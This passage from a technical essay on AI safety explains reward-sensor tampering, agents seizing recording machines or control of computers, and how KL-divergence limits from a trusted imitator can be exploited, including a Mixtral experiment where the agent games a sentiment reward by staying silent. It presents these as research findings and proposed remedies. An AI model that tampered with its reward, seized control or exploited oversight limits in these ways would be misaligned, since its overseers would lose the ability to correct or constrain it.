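which doesn't contain the observed reward. Losing is now worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn, because a reward it actually observes changes its beliefs. It just can't choose an action that would be expected to shift them in a particular direction.

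They also tried the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor that reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose among consistency-preserving actions, which under most settings led only to states with a working sensor.

The designers have to make $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor works, but they don't have to list the ways of tampering. In the toy model, with seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states with a working sensor were enough to recover $C$ from $B$. It is an open question whether two Solomonoff-style priors, one over environments and one over utility functions, could agree closely enough, and whether the approach extends from one action to many.

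The mechanism hypothesis also comes back in a new form. Some utility functions value the sensor's report itself:

$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s) = d_s\big(u'(s)\big)$$

where $u'$ is whatever function generates the reward before it reaches the sensor. Everitt and Hutter point out that functions of this type fit the observed reward whether or not the agent has tampered, so evidence never removes them. They suggest that such functions may have too little prior weight to matter, which is again a claim about description length. Designers could exclude them by allowing only utility functions that ignore the sensor, but this requires them to find the sensor in the agent's representation of the world, which may be as opaque as a neural network.

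The consistency condition seems to block the simplest case, a sensor fixed at 1, even if $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ has a lot of weight. The fixed sensor makes a reward of 1 certain, but $C$ gives that reward a probability below 1 as long as a task function that gives the tampered state 0 keeps some weight. A real agent would have to accept approximate agreement, however. If it tolerated a difference of 1 per cent, the condition would no longer block this case once functions like $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$ had 99 per cent of the weight, which a lead of 6.6 bits over the task functions would give them. Everitt and Hutter list sensitivity to such approximations among their open questions.

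Inferring the goal from a person's behaviour instead of from rewards leaves a similar ambiguity. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen describes an agent that tries to infer the purpose of human actions from recordings of them. It could conclude that the person wanted the actions' effects in the world, or that she wanted human-like actions to appear in the machine that records them, since her actions reliably led to both. An agent that believed the second explanation would take over the machine to keep such recordings coming. Cohen thinks it is a little more plausible here than with reward that the agent would dismiss the explanation based on the mechanism from the start.

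### Staying close to a trusted person

Cohen says in the same interview that he would prefer people to build agents that only imitate humans, because no human has ever taken over the world. Pure imitation gives up most of what reinforcement learning offers, though, so a popular compromise is to let an agent pursue reward but penalise it for departing from a trusted policy. Developers train language models this way. They start with a model that predicts human text, then train it for reward while limiting its *KL divergence* from the original:

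$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log_2 \frac{\pi(x)}{\xi(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\xi$ is the imitation, and $x$ runs over possible sequences of actions. The divergence is how much evidence, in bits, an observer of $\pi$'s actions should expect to get that they came from $\pi$ and not from $\xi$. A policy with finite divergence can never take an action to which $\xi$ gives zero probability.

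A good imitator rarely gives anything zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this defeats the compromise when the imitator is a Bayesian one that uses the Solomonoff prior. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, for instance the sum of its rewards, and let $E$ be an event that has never happened before. For any target $v$ below the best achievable value, once $E$ happens there is a policy that exceeds the target and satisfies

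$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d$$

The third term is the length of a program that outputs a number needed as input to the search for such a policy. Here $h$ is the history so far, and the constant $d$ covers the code for the search itself.

The proof relies on the same kind of tie as the one between the task and mechanism hypotheses. For every program that imitates the trusted person, there is another that does the same until $E$ happens and then switches to maximising $U$. The second program is longer only by the terms in the bound. Since $E$ has never happened, both programs predict the past equally well, and the second keeps its share of the weight however much data the imitator has seen. The agent can follow the second program and incur a penalty of no more than the extra bits.

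The program contains only an instruction to search for a high-reward policy, so it doesn't have to spell out the plan for a seizure. If the four terms come to 180 bits, the average over a lifetime of a million actions is 0.00018 bits per action, so a limit on that average has to be very tight to exclude a seizure. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

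The direction of the divergence also matters. Training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \xi)$ small by making the imitation cover what the trusted person does, but the imitation may still do things the person never would. If the person never takes an action and the imitation takes it one time in a thousand, a policy identical to the imitation has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the person.

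In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen makes the same point about *quantilisers*, agents that imitate a person but restrict themselves to, say, the best one-in-a-trillion of the things she might do. An imitator that can't rule out some strange plan might give it a probability of one in a million. That is about 20 bits of improbability, and the quantiliser's restriction allows about 40, so it may choose the plan even though no human ever would.

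### An experiment with a language model

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the researchers looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model they describe as nearly state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as the student. The agent's reward was a separate sentiment model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. Over an episode of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent's total divergence from Mixtral's own behaviour as the teacher could not exceed about 14 bits in some runs and 29 in others.

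The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was silent too, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, while the agent established the pattern. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode.

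A budget of 14 bits allows behaviour that the imitation produces about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly stay silent when a student says, "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than the low-budget agent's in 85 per cent of pairs, and better than the high-budget agent's in 89 per cent.

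The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions, because the simple behaviour here is silence, and the paper acknowledges that silence's simplicity doesn't come from being optimal.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to change the imitator. It takes a set of its most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns, rather than averaging over its models. If one model gives two possible actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator assigns 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a human what to do.

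If the set of models includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any limit on the agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person. If that person would never try to take over the computer, the agent won't either, whether it attributes reward to the task or to the mechanism.

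Program length determines how cautious this imitator has to be. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every likelier model. To keep the true model $\mu$ in the set forever with probability $1 - \delta$, the designers must choose $\alpha < \delta\, w(\mu)$. If the true model takes 1,000 bits and they accept a 1 per cent risk, the set initially contains every program of up to 1,006 bits. That many programs will disagree about almost everything, so the imitator will ask for help constantly at first. The requests become rare later because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

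No one knows how to approximate this imitator in practice, so the authors have no experiments with it. They expect it to limit how far the agent can surpass humans, because it excludes behavior radically unlike a person's.

*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* describes a different kind of cautious agent, one that believes a new scheme could lead to a large loss, $-L$. Once it is used to high rewards, it has much to lose by trying such a scheme. A trusted mentor takes control whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold. In the earlier calculation of a risky test, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing all later reward meant that the mechanism hypothesis needed a weight of 0.4 per cent to be worth testing. With the same chance of a loss of 100 per step instead of a reward of 0, the hypothesis would need a weight of about 50 per cent.

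The work proves that this agent's average shortfall from its best mentor shrinks to zero, and that the agent's own planning never causes a low-complexity event that a mentor has not already caused. A short description is an advantage for the second guarantee, which covers the agent overwriting its own reward if a short enough program can recognise when that happens.
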